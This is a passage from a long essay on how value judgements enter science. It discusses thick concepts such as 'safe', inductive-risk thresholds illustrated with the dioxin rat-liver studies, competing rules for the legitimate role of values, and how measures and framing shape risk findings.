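If Väyrynen is right, an expert can use a thick word and explicitly set aside the verdict that usually comes with it. The word may still not be neutral, because Väyrynen allows that its descriptive part can contain a second evaluation. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, for example, a courageous person accepts the risk of harm for the sake of *greater goods*, so an expert who calls someone courageous without meaning it as praise is still judging which goods are greater.

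### Mixed claims

Describing a single case is enough for the king, but a social scientist who wants to know whether cruel regimes provoke rebellions needs a general measure of cruelty, because the claim has to cover regimes that nobody has described yet. Somebody has to choose that measure. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such generalisations "mixed claims", meaning empirical hypotheses about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. The judgement can be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person).

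Alexandrova cites earlier philosophers who found value judgements in particular fields, including John Dupré on rape and Julian Reiss on inflation. What counts as rape depends on what counts as consent, which is partly a moral question. Measuring inflation requires a price index that weights goods by somebody's spending, and pensioners spend differently from students.

Her own subject is well-being. When psychologists say that long commutes go with lower well-being, they may mean a worse balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, less satisfaction with life, or less flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice of measure can change the result. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that high income improves how people rate their lives but not their emotional well-being. On those findings, whether growth makes people better off would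 depend on the measure, though later researchers have disputed the finding about emotional well-being.

In 1961, Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep such judgements out of science. He distinguished appraising something, which means judging it by a standard one endorses, from estimating how far it meets a given standard. On this approach, "happiness can reduce well-being" becomes "if well-being means functioning well over a whole life, happiness can reduce it", which people can accept even if they reject the definition.

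Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition. Researchers cannot take it from the public, because people disagree, and they cannot test every definition ever held, since some involve knowledge of God or states of meditation. She opposes leaving the choice entirely to philosophers or voters, because value questions recur throughout a study, for example when a psychologist decides which kinds of parental involvement count as healthy. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists consider attachment essential to children's well-being partly because they know how growing up in institutions affects orphans.

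Peters (2020), in *Values in science: assessing the case for mixed claims*, concludes that none of this refutes Nagel. Researchers can report how many people hold each definition, or choose one because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers and officials doing their jobs properly would ask the psychologists about the orphans. Peters is right that researchers can assert the "if" sentence without accepting the definition. But he concedes that a small scientific elite could produce perfectly objective findings based on an obscure theory of well-being. The public could have good moral objections to this, and rewriting the findings as conditionals would not answer them.

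Alexandrova worries about two dangers in particular. Scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She quotes a British Treasury economist as saying that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". She proposes three rules:

1. Find the value judgements in the methods and measures, and state them, along with the main alternatives.
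2. Check whether the finding holds on all the main views of well-being. If it does, the disagreement does not matter for this purpose.
3. If it does not, choose the measure through public deliberation that includes researchers, the officials who will use the results and a sample of the people affected.

Her example of the third rule is a consultation that the UK Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing. The final version combined happiness and life satisfaction with objective indicators such as life expectancy. Alexandrova says that the office settled the experts' disputes by including as many items as was practical. This put off part of the problem, since somebody still has to decide whether the country is doing better if life expectancy rises while satisfaction falls. She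 admits that deliberation on the scale she wants is expensive and might achieve little. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* argues that the field's legitimacy depends on making the value judgements openly and with the people concerned, not on getting well-being "right".

### What happens to "safe"

The philosopher Niklas Möller argues that "risk" and "safety" are thick concepts too, although many risk analysts treat both as matters of physical fact. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder defines risk as the realistic possibility of "a negative event or a harm" that is not certain to happen. The possibility may be entirely factual, but an event counts as a harm only by some standard of what is bad for people. As with "courageous", the evaluation is part of the description, so an analyst can't remove it by adopting a neutral tone. A project reported in CORDIS, the European Union's database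 of the research it funds, also classified both concepts as thick. It concluded that the evaluative side of risk does not threaten the objective side but does call for more deliberation in risk analysis.

Suppose a regulator wants to replace "the drug is safe" with something that people can check whatever their values. An invented version might read:

> Among 100,000 adults who take this drug for a year, about 4 more develop liver failure than among 100,000 similar adults who do not take it. The limit for drugs of this type is 10.

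The new statement is more precise, and two people who disagree about how cautious to be can both accept it. But it leaves out much of what "safe" meant. "Safe" covered every serious harm, including ones nobody had thought to name, while the replacement covers only liver failure. The regulator could add strokes, birth defects, addiction and more, but the list would have to stop somewhere. Whether a drug counts as "safe" also depends on what it is for, since doctors accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a hay fever tablet. And patients who heard "safe" knew whether to worry, whereas a patient who hears "4 against a limit of 10" may simply ask whether that means the drug is safe.

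Choosing which harm to count does reintroduce an evaluation. The regulator counted liver failure and not drowsiness because liver failure is worse. People may even disagree about whether an effect is a harm. A drug that stops ovulation harms a woman who is trying to conceive, while another woman may take it for that effect. But both women can accept the same figure for how often it happens. The regulator's values explain why it counted a particular effect, but they do not affect whether the count is correct. Similarly, it is a fact that the regulator has set the limit at 10, but whether that is low enough is a value judgement.

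A critic could still object that "liver failure" is evaluative, because it presupposes a view of what livers ought to do. The regulator could then replace it with a level of some substance in the blood. In practice this is rarely necessary, because nobody in the dispute thinks that livers should fail. Unpacking a thick word can stop once everyone involved would apply the new words to the same cases.

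When a particular claim uses a word that both describes and evaluates, separating the two is laborious but possible. Experts can say what happened, how often, and by whose standard it counts as harm. Forecasters who use terms such as "existential catastrophe" or "disempowerment" have the same work to do. Separation is harder when the word names the thing people want to know about, such as well-being. A count of hospital visits or happy days is not well-being, so a government that replaces the word with a count is measuring something else. Researchers can at most offer a finding for each of several definitions, and the choice between those definitions remains a value judgement however carefully they state it.

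## The cost of error and the proper roles of values

Scientists can give a regulator a figure for liver failure instead of saying "the drug is safe", and people with different values can then read the claim in the same way. But somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to assert that figure. Drug trials follow a limited number of patients for a limited time, so the figure could be too low or too high. If it is too low, patients will suffer liver failure that nobody warned them about, and if it is too high, doctors may withhold a useful drug. Philosophers call the risk of such errors inductive risk, and many think it obliges scientists to make value judgements during their research.

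### Rudner's argument

The best-known version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) Other philosophers had argued that science involves values because a society has to value science in order to have any, because researchers choose problems that matter to them, and because scientists have prejudices like everyone else. Rudner found these arguments weak. Deciding what to study comes before the study itself, and a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out of it. He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements:

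1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Scientists should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. They can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Both examples come from industrial quality control, where inspectors judge a whole batch by testing a sample, but Rudner thought the point applied generally.

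Rudner also raised a case where a mistake would have been far worse. Before the Manhattan Project scientists set off the first atomic bomb or ran their early nuclear reactor in Chicago above its critical level, they needed some assurance that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread. He asked how high a probability they had demanded, why they thought it was high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question in this form at all. Physicists could try to calculate the chance of a runaway reaction, but they could not determine from physics alone whether one in a million was small enough.

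Rudner's conclusion concerns the logic of scientific method. He left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether working scientists notice that they make value judgements. If scientists make these judgements without noticing, he thought, an essential part of their method is "scientifically out of control".

### How sure is sure enough

Douglas (2000) recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the philosopher Carl Hempel treated accepting a hypothesis as a decision with four possible outcomes. A scientist can accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Hempel argued that nobody can judge whether a rule for accepting hypotheses is adequate without first deciding how good or bad each outcome is.

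Expected utility turns this into a formula. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Let A be the loss from wrongly accepting it and R the loss from wrongly rejecting it, each compared with what the right decision would have brought. Someone who accepts the hypothesis is wrong with probability 1 − p, so their expected loss is (1 − p) × A. Someone who rejects it is wrong with probability p and has an expected loss of p × R. Accepting is the better choice when

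(1 − p) × A < p × R

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + R), and dividing by A + R gives the threshold:

p > A / (A + R)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If the mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the threshold is 99%. Suppose the first ratio applies to the belt buckles and the second to the drug. If inspectors are 90% sure that each batch is sound, they should ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

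The threshold can also be very low. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* gives the example of emergency rooms, where doctors treat many people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real one. Courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If sending home a patient with a heart attack is 99 times as bad as needlessly keeping a healthy one, doctors should keep anyone with more than a 1% chance of having a heart attack. If a runaway reaction would have been a million times as bad as cancelling the atomic bomb test, the scientists needed to be about 99.9999% sure that the reaction would not happen. Many people would put the ratio far higher.

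The formula keeps values and evidence apart because p does not depend on A or R. An inspector who learns that the drug is for children should demand a higher p, but has learned nothing about how toxic the batch is. Hempel also insisted that value judgements lend no support to a hypothesis. Strict separation becomes difficult when a scientist says "the batch is not toxic", which tells people that p has passed a threshold but not what the threshold was. A scientist who reported only p, as Jeffrey proposed, would leave others to set the threshold.

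Line 4 of the argument is also open to question when nobody will act on the result. Hempel suggested that scientists should then weigh mistakes by the aims of science, such as building a reliable and well-organised body of knowledge. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin argued in 1982 that practical losses concern the people who apply a theory, not the scientist who assesses it. Douglas replies that scientists' mistakes can do harm because the public treats scientists as authorities, and that they are not exempt from considering this harm. She also points out that scientists make choices that risk error long before they accept or reject a theory, and that politicians cannot weigh the possible losses because they do not know about these choices.

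### Dioxin and the rat livers

Her main example is research on whether dioxin, a highly toxic chlorine compound, causes cancer. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years. Groups of 50 female rats received 1, 10 or 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight each day, and another 86 received none. Regulators relied heavily on the study when they set limits for dioxin in the environment.

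Some rats develop tumours without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how big a difference between the dosed and undosed rats they will treat as a real effect. They usually do this by choosing a significance level. At the 5% level, a harmless chemical would appear to cause cancer in about one test out of twenty. A stricter level of 1% makes these false positives rarer, but researchers then miss real effects more often (false negatives). Using more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

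False positives tend to lead to rules that are stricter than necessary, which cost industry money, and false negatives to rules that are too lax, which harm public health. Researchers usually set doses a factor of ten apart, so Douglas reckons that a false negative can make the official "safe" dose at least ten times too high. Most scientists use the significance level customary in their field. Douglas argues that anyone who chose a level deliberately would have to compare the two harms, but she does not argue that the customary levels have worked badly. Rudner had already quoted a statistics textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

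The next choice was what to count as a tumour. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times:

| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 rats (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
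| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

All three counts show far more tumours at the two higher doses and no increase at the lowest, but they differ on the size of the effect. Once the rate among undosed rats is subtracted, the middle dose seems to give tumours to an extra 30% of rats on the first count, 35% on the second and 16% on the third. The seven pathologists who made the 1990 count could not agree, so they classified the slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards.

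The threshold formula shows how values can affect such a count. Suppose two pathologists look at the same patch of tissue and agree that there is a 40% chance that it is a tumour. One thinks missing a tumour is twice as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1/3 and she counts it. The other thinks the reverse, so his threshold is 2/3 and he doesn't count it. Their totals will differ even though they agree about the evidence, and a regulator sees only the totals. A regulator who adds a safety margin to the first pathologist's figures may allow for the same danger twice, as Ben did with the inflated forecast.

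One remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose, so that a general tendency to see tumours, or not to see them, would affect every group alike. Douglas favours such blinding where it works, but it could not work fully here. Livers from the two higher doses, which supplied most of the doubtful slides, often had visible damage that revealed they were from higher-dose rats. The pathologists could also have reported doubtful slides as a separate category, which would have left more of the decision to the regulator.

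The table doesn't show that values caused the differences between the counts. The 1990 panel used a newer classification of liver abnormalities, which may account for much of the drop. But Douglas's argument is about what pathologists ought to consider when they are unsure how to read a slide and know how regulators will use the answer, and it doesn't depend on anyone having been biased.

Regulators also needed a dose-response model, a rule for estimating from the rat results what dioxin does at much lower doses. Under a threshold model, the chemical has no effect below a certain dose, while under a linear model without a threshold, the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The old maxim in toxicology that the dose makes the poison favours a threshold. Research on radiation favours the linear model, because a single particle can damage a cell that later grows into a tumour. Dioxin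 doesn't clearly fit either model, because it seems to promote the growth of damaged cells without causing the damage itself.

The rat study leaves open whether there is a threshold dose below which dioxin does not cause cancer. Rats on the lowest dose had no more tumours than undosed rats, which suggests a threshold. But an extra risk of 1% would mean only half an extra case in a group of 50 rats, too few for the study to detect, and 10,000 extra cases in a population of a million people. The 1990 count gives another reason to suspect a threshold, because 8 of the 9 livers with tumours at the middle dose, and all 18 at the highest, also showed acute poisoning. Dioxin may cause liver cancer only by killing so many cells that the liver has to regrow quickly, and that sort of poisoning usually has a threshold. But the poisoning and the tumours may merely occur together, since dioxin promotes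 tumours in other organs as well.

Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Douglas concludes that scientists choosing between two plausible models should consider who would suffer if they chose wrongly. She exempts cases where the chance of error is negligible, where nobody could foresee the consequences, or where an error would matter only to other researchers, as in work on beams of atoms.

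### Douglas's rule

Once values have a place in judging evidence, a researcher might use them to reject any unwelcome result. Douglas tries to prevent this by limiting the role values may play. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice or conclusion, and an indirect role when it helps set how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. Douglas allows values a direct role when scientists choose projects and methods. Someone may study malaria because it kills children, or refuse to run an experiment because the subjects have not consented. When scientists judge evidence, she allows values only an indirect role.

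Two hypothetical toxicologists live in a town where most people work at a weedkiller factory, and they read a study that finds the weedkiller causes kidney tumours in rats. The first rejects the result because he does not want the factory to close. The second asks for another study with more rats, because closing the factory by mistake would ruin hundreds of families. Both care about the jobs, but the first treats them as if they were evidence about whether the weedkiller causes tumours, while the second uses them to decide how much evidence to ask for.

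If a larger study finds the same thing, the second toxicologist should accept the result, provided p has now passed her threshold, but the first has no reason to change his mind, because the result is still unwelcome. Douglas similarly says that values in an indirect role matter less as uncertainty shrinks. This follows from the formula because, as long as wrongly clearing the weedkiller would do some harm, R is more than zero and the threshold is below 1, so strong enough evidence can always raise p past it.

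### Where the rule becomes unclear

*Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* (Elliott 2011) identifies at least three ways to distinguish direct from indirect roles for values. On the first, the evidence reading, a value acts directly when someone treats it as support for the truth of a hypothesis, and indirectly when it sets the standard for accepting one. On the second, the consequences reading, a value acts directly when a scientist is trying to bring about the effects of accepting a hypothesis, and indirectly when the scientist is worried about the unintended effects of a mistake. On the third, which concerns the scientist's attitude, a value acts directly when it contributes to believing a hypothesis, and indirectly when it contributes to accepting it as a basis for action. Elliott thinks it may be too early to tell how well the third would work. He finds the evidence reading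 in Hempel and thinks Douglas means the consequences reading, despite some wording that suggests otherwise.

The evidence reading and the consequences reading give the same result for the two toxicologists, but they can give different results for another of Elliott's cases. A scientist at a regulatory agency hates the chemical industry and picks a dose-response model that tends to overstate the danger of chemicals. Suppose he doesn't think his hatred makes the model any more likely to be correct, but demands very strong evidence before he will use a less cautious one, hoping that strict regulation will cost the companies money. He has kept to the rule on the evidence reading, because his values only set a standard of evidence, but he has broken it on the consequences reading, because he intends the financial damage. A colleague who chose the same model and published the same paper purely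 to avoid clearing a dangerous chemical by mistake would be keeping to the rule on both readings.

Elliott doubts that the scientist could reliably tell which motive he had acted on. Other people would find it even harder, since journals do not ask researchers about their motives. If two members of a team had acceptable motives and a third did not, it is unclear whether their joint paper would count as junk science. Douglas suggests watching whether the influence of a value fades as evidence accumulates, as it did with the second toxicologist. Elliott answers that this could take too long to be useful, and that a stubborn researcher can always claim that the mistake in question would be especially terrible. He still thinks the distinction could belong to an ideal of good science even if nobody can use it to police scientists.

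Douglas argues that scientists should consider the effects of being wrong but not the effects of being right. She reasons that scientists, like other people, must not cause harm through recklessness or negligence, but have no general duty to produce the best results for society. Elliott replies that someone who judges actions by all their consequences would want a complete cost-benefit analysis, and so would have no reason to separate the two kinds of effects.

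The threshold formula makes the consequences reading still harder to defend. R is the loss from rejecting a true hypothesis rather than accepting it, which is also the gain from rightly accepting it. A scientist who counts the lives lost if regulators wrongly clear a poison has also counted the lives saved if they rightly ban it. Whether she is worrying about a mistake or hoping for a good result may therefore depend only on how she describes the same lives. The evidence reading avoids this problem because it does not depend on which consequences she has in mind.

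### Reaching the same result by moving the threshold

The evidence reading also has a weakness, which the philosophers Daniel Steel and Kyle Whyte show with an imaginary drug company. Hudson, a critic of Douglas, retells the case. The company has uncertain data on its drug's side effects, so it raises the standard of proof for side effects until the evidence falls short. It never treats its profits as evidence that the drug is harmless.

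In the formula, the hypothesis is that the drug causes harm. If the company considers only its own money, A is the sales it would lose by wrongly accepting that hypothesis, and R is what an undetected side effect would eventually cost it. If A is 99 times R, the company can ignore a side effect that is 95% likely to be real. It would then announce the same conclusion as a company that rejected the evidence merely because it was unwelcome.

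Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, treats demanding ever stronger evidence to avoid an unwelcome conclusion as an abuse of values. She groups it with tobacco companies' use of research to confuse the public and the choice of laboratory animals that will not react to the chemical being tested. She argues that scientists must value inquiry itself and must not let their other values determine the result in advance. She also notes that the researchers in all these cases hid their aims, and she wants scientists to be open about the values behind their judgements.

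This is a good answer to a company that keeps moving the threshold, but its implications are less clear for one that openly sets a threshold of 99% before the trial and then sticks to it. That threshold is wrong because the company left the patients out of R. If it counted their injuries in full, R might exceed A and the threshold would fall below 50%. Leaving them out is a moral mistake about whose losses matter, and we cannot detect it with a rule about the role of values. Hicks (2014) compares feminist values in archaeology with commercial values in drug research, finds that Douglas's distinction does not deal adequately with either, and likewise looks to ethics for a solution.

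Hudson himself objects more broadly that moral and political values, even in an indirect role, generally make reasoning less likely to reach the truth. Douglas and Elliott replied jointly that values are not evidence and only determine how much evidence a conclusion needs. They also pointed to cases in fields such as primatology and cardiology where opposition to sexism had made research more accurate. Hudson grants those cases but says that opposition to sexism is not generally a guide to truth, and that science students who want to discover true theories are better off studying statistics.

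Hudson is right that a value can have the same effect on what scientists accept as contrary evidence would. But Douglas can use the formula to answer the general charge of bias. Any threshold will lead scientists to accept some false claims or miss some true ones, and even a researcher who always demanded a probability of 95%, whatever the topic, would be making the first mistake rare and the second common.

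A fixed standard for accepting claims may still have a social advantage. The philosopher Stephen John worries that the public will not know what to make of scientists who say one thing to officials, another in a journal and a third in a newspaper. If scientists held to one standard everywhere, people would at least know what it means when a scientist accepts a claim. Hudson reports that Douglas and Elliott are willing to consider fixed standards adopted by convention for this purpose. This argument supports something close to the value-free ideal, but it rests on a social value.

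### Rival rules

In *Environmental justice, values, and scientific expertise* (2012), Steel and Whyte propose replacing Douglas's rule with one based on the difference between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Roughly, non-epistemic values such as profit or public health may influence research as long as they do not override epistemic standards. The drug company breaks this rule because its tests would no longer reveal real harm, and we can see this without guessing its motives. Steel and Whyte apply both rules to a dispute over research on environmental justice, which concerns who bears the burden of pollution, and argue that theirs has several advantages.

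Their rule depends on a border between epistemic and non-epistemic values that is not sharp. It also requires someone to judge when a strict standard hinders the search for truth. A trial with a significance level of 5% will find more real side effects than one with a level of 1%, but it will also report more that do not exist, and accuracy alone does not determine which trial is better.

Matthew Brown, another philosopher of science, thinks Douglas's rule restricts values too much. Douglas compares a direct role for values in judging evidence to wishful thinking. Brown replies that a considered value judgement is more than a wish, because people can give reasons for it and revise it in light of experience. He sees no general reason to let evidence automatically override values, and thinks researchers should test the two together. He also suggests that a value may be a legitimate reason for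 accepting a scientific claim that contains a thick concept.

Conservation biology has a case that seems to fit. In 2012 a group of biologists led by Richard Frankham argued that conservationists should define "species" in whatever way does most to protect biodiversity. They opposed counting an isolated population as a species whenever biologists can tell it apart from others, because conservationists might then refuse to interbreed small populations that badly needed it. Here the value of biodiversity directly supports the biologists' conclusion. But Douglas could reply that they were choosing a definition, which is more like choosing a method than judging evidence. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature recognised two species of African elephant instead of one, and moved them from "vulnerable" to "endangered" and "critically endangered". Better protection might be a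 reason to prefer a definition that separates the two, but it is not evidence that they differ in the ways the definition requires.

Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, argue that philosophers should stop debating the value-free ideal and concentrate on telling legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones. The older demarcation problem was how to tell science from pseudoscience. Holman describes the new task as distinguishing between managing the risk of error, which is unavoidable, and distorting the research. He and Wilholt sort the existing proposals by the test each one uses for legitimacy. The replies to the drug company differ in this way. Douglas looks at the role a value plays, Steel and Whyte at what happens to epistemic standards, and John at the conventions scientists share with the public.

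A single test may not catch every bad influence on research. Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, draw this lesson from the older problem of distinguishing science from non-science. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, but many claims in astrology pass this test, and some basic principles of physics do not straightforwardly pass it. Resnik and Elliott therefore suggest judging research by how well it meets a list of epistemic and ethical norms, much as inspectors grade hygiene. A court or a drug regulator can check whether a trial had enough patients, a control group and proper records without knowing anyone's motives. But people can still disagree about a study that meets only some of the norms. *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”* (2022), after surveying fifty years of environmental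 and health policy, likewise doubts that a single strategy suits every setting in which scientists give advice.

Recent debate partly concerns whose values should set the threshold. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, proposes a return to decision theory. A popular alternative is that scientists should use democratically endorsed values. Another work with the same main title, *Managing Values in Science* (2026), argues that doing this throughout policy-relevant research would significantly harm science, and favours a systematic pluralism of values instead. The democratic proposal would be hard to follow in the rat liver case. No electorate has said how many needless regulations it would accept to avoid missing one tumour, and if a new government changed its priorities, pathologists might have to count the same slides differently.

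Douglas's position in 2023 is closer to pluralism. She wants scientific communities whose members hold varied values and criticise one another, and she wants scientists to state their values so that people can find experts who judge as they would. In the rat liver case, each group of pathologists would explain how it had handled doubtful slides and why. A regulator who weighed the two errors differently would then know whether to suspect that the count was too high or too low, but someone would have to re-examine the slides to find out by how much.

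## Choosing the question, the measure and the frame

All three groups of pathologists were answering the same question, whether dioxin gives rats liver tumours. Somebody had chosen that question before the study began. The US National Academies ask whether a risk assessment should cover a narrow class of compounds, such as dioxins, or thousands of organochlorines, the much larger family that includes them. A study of dioxins can support a limit on dioxins, while a study of the whole family might support using less chlorine. The choice between them would affect which policy had evidence behind it, even if neither study contained a mistake.

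The fourth position listed at the start of the report is that accurate findings can favour a policy because of what researchers measured and how they described it. Much of the argument is about endpoints, the outcomes that a study or forecast measures.

### Did coal mines become safer?

The psychologist Slovic (1997), in *The Risk Game*, borrows an example from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky in accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly riskier in accidental deaths per thousand miners. The official American figures, in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, show how this happened (MSHA is the federal mine safety agency):

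| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Mines produced roughly as much coal in 1970 as in 1950, so deaths per million tons fell by more than half. The two measures are connected by a simple identity:

deaths per ton = deaths per miner × miners per ton

The number of miners per ton of coal fell by about 70% as machines replaced workers, so deaths per ton fell even though deaths per miner rose by 35%. Slovic says that deaths per ton is the more appropriate measure from a national point of view, because the country needs a certain amount of coal. A union leader may care more about deaths per thousand miners, because the members want to know how likely they are to be killed at work.

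The choice of years matters too. If we compare 1951 with 1969 instead, deaths per thousand miners *fall* from 1.78 to 1.52. A single disaster can change the rate for a year, so an average over several years is safer. The rate averaged 1.54 over the five years centred on 1950 and 1.55 over the five centred on 1970. Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, likewise found no decline in the death rate of underground miners between 1950 and 1969. The rise in Slovic's example therefore depends on the years chosen, but the two measures differ either way, because accidental deaths per ton fell sharply while a miner's risk of dying in an accident stayed about the same. Neither measure counts miners who died of lung disease from coal dust.

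The coal figures support Slovic's claim that whoever defines risk controls which solution looks rational. An official who judged mines by deaths per ton might have seen no need for new safety laws in 1970, while one who looked at deaths per miner could have pointed to twenty years without progress. The figures do not support his stronger conclusion, that dangers are real but there is no such thing as "objective risk", because a mine owner and a union leader can check the same deaths and payrolls.

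### Deaths and years of life

In *Defining Risk*, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984) call defining risk "a political act", because a definition expresses its authors' values about which harms matter more. They applied their approach to six energy technologies and found that the ranking depended on the definition.

A small invented example shows how two accurate totals can put hazards in opposite orders. Suppose that a city can afford to eliminate one of two hazards:

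| | Deaths per year | Average years of life lost per death | Life-years lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Road crashes | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

Pollution kills five times as many people, but crashes cost twice as many years of life because their victims are younger. A council that counts deaths should clean the air, and one that counts life-years should fix the roads. Many people would want to give some weight to both. They could score each hazard as its deaths plus *k* times its life-years, where *k* says how much each lost year adds to the badness of a death:

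- Air pollution: 100 + 500*k*
- Road crashes: 20 + 1,000*k*

The scores are equal when *k* is 0.16. Crashes count as worse for anyone who sets *k* higher, that is, anyone who thinks losing about six years of life is at least as bad as the fixed part of a death. The council can learn from hospital records how many people died and how old they were, but not what *k* should be.

Slovic argues that a count of deaths isn't neutral either, because treating all deaths as equal is a value judgement. This is true when a council uses the count to rank hazards, but a statistician who only publishes the number of deaths has not claimed that they are all equally bad.

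People may want to take more than age into account. Slovic asks whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than one an adult knowingly accepts, and whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 in one plane crash. Counting deaths also gives the same weight to people who benefited from a dangerous technology and people who got nothing from it. According to another National Academies report, a single summary figure can frustrate readers who want to consider different injuries or deaths separately, and one way to help them is to give a separate estimate for each harmful effect.

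### Equivalent descriptions

Even when everyone agrees on the endpoint, an adviser has to choose how to word the result. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students the same problem in different words. The students, at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, answered short questionnaires in class. Both groups read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and had to choose between two programmes, assuming that the scientific estimates were exact.

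| Group | The certain option | Chose it | The gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 people are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Second (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 people die | 78% |

If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means that 400 die, so both versions offer the same certain option and the same gamble. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular student was inconsistent. But 72% took the certain option in the first version and 78% took the gamble in the second. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have made both choices, because the two percentages add up to 150%.

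The two descriptions are arguably not quite equivalent. The certain option in the first description doesn't specify what happens to the other 400 people, so a student could have read it as "at least 200 will be saved", just as "Gerald asked three questions" can mean that he asked at least three. Someone who read it that way had a good reason to prefer it. This objection is weaker against another study that Slovic describes, in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 68% of surgery patients would be alive after a year, and others that 32% would have died. These figures account for all the patients, yet 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about death.

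The framing effect was as strong for physicians as for laypeople. Tversky and Kahneman also report seeing the reversal among university faculty and physicians, but give no figures for these groups. Expertise therefore does not reliably protect people from framing when they make a choice. Participants in both studies were given the numbers, and neither study tested whether framing affects how experts estimate a probability or whether experts choose frames to get the policy they want.

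An adviser may have no neutral way to describe a choice. A doctor has to mention survival or death, and Slovic thinks that often no single frame is right. The obvious remedy is to give both. Tversky and Kahneman did not try this with the disease problem, but another of their experiments suggests that a fuller presentation can help. They asked 150 people to make two choices about money, each between a sure thing and a gamble. Most chose a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better because the gain is larger and the loss smaller at the same odds. When a different group of 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

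That worked because one pair was better by anyone's standards. In the disease problem, someone who sees both descriptions still has to decide whether saving 200 people for certain is worth giving up a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But the decision would then depend on what they think of the outcomes rather than on which description they read.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

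Researchers also make many small choices between collecting data and publishing a result. To find out how much these choices matter, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data consisted of immigration figures and up to five waves of an international survey in 31 countries. The survey had six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions, health care and jobs.

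The organisers tried to remove the usual temptations by giving co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever they found, and by requiring each team to submit its plan before running its main analysis. Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results, and no two were identical.

A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. About 17% were significantly positive, and the rest, a little over half, could not be distinguished from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, since some gave separate answers for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it. A minister who commissioned only one of these teams could have received any of the three answers.

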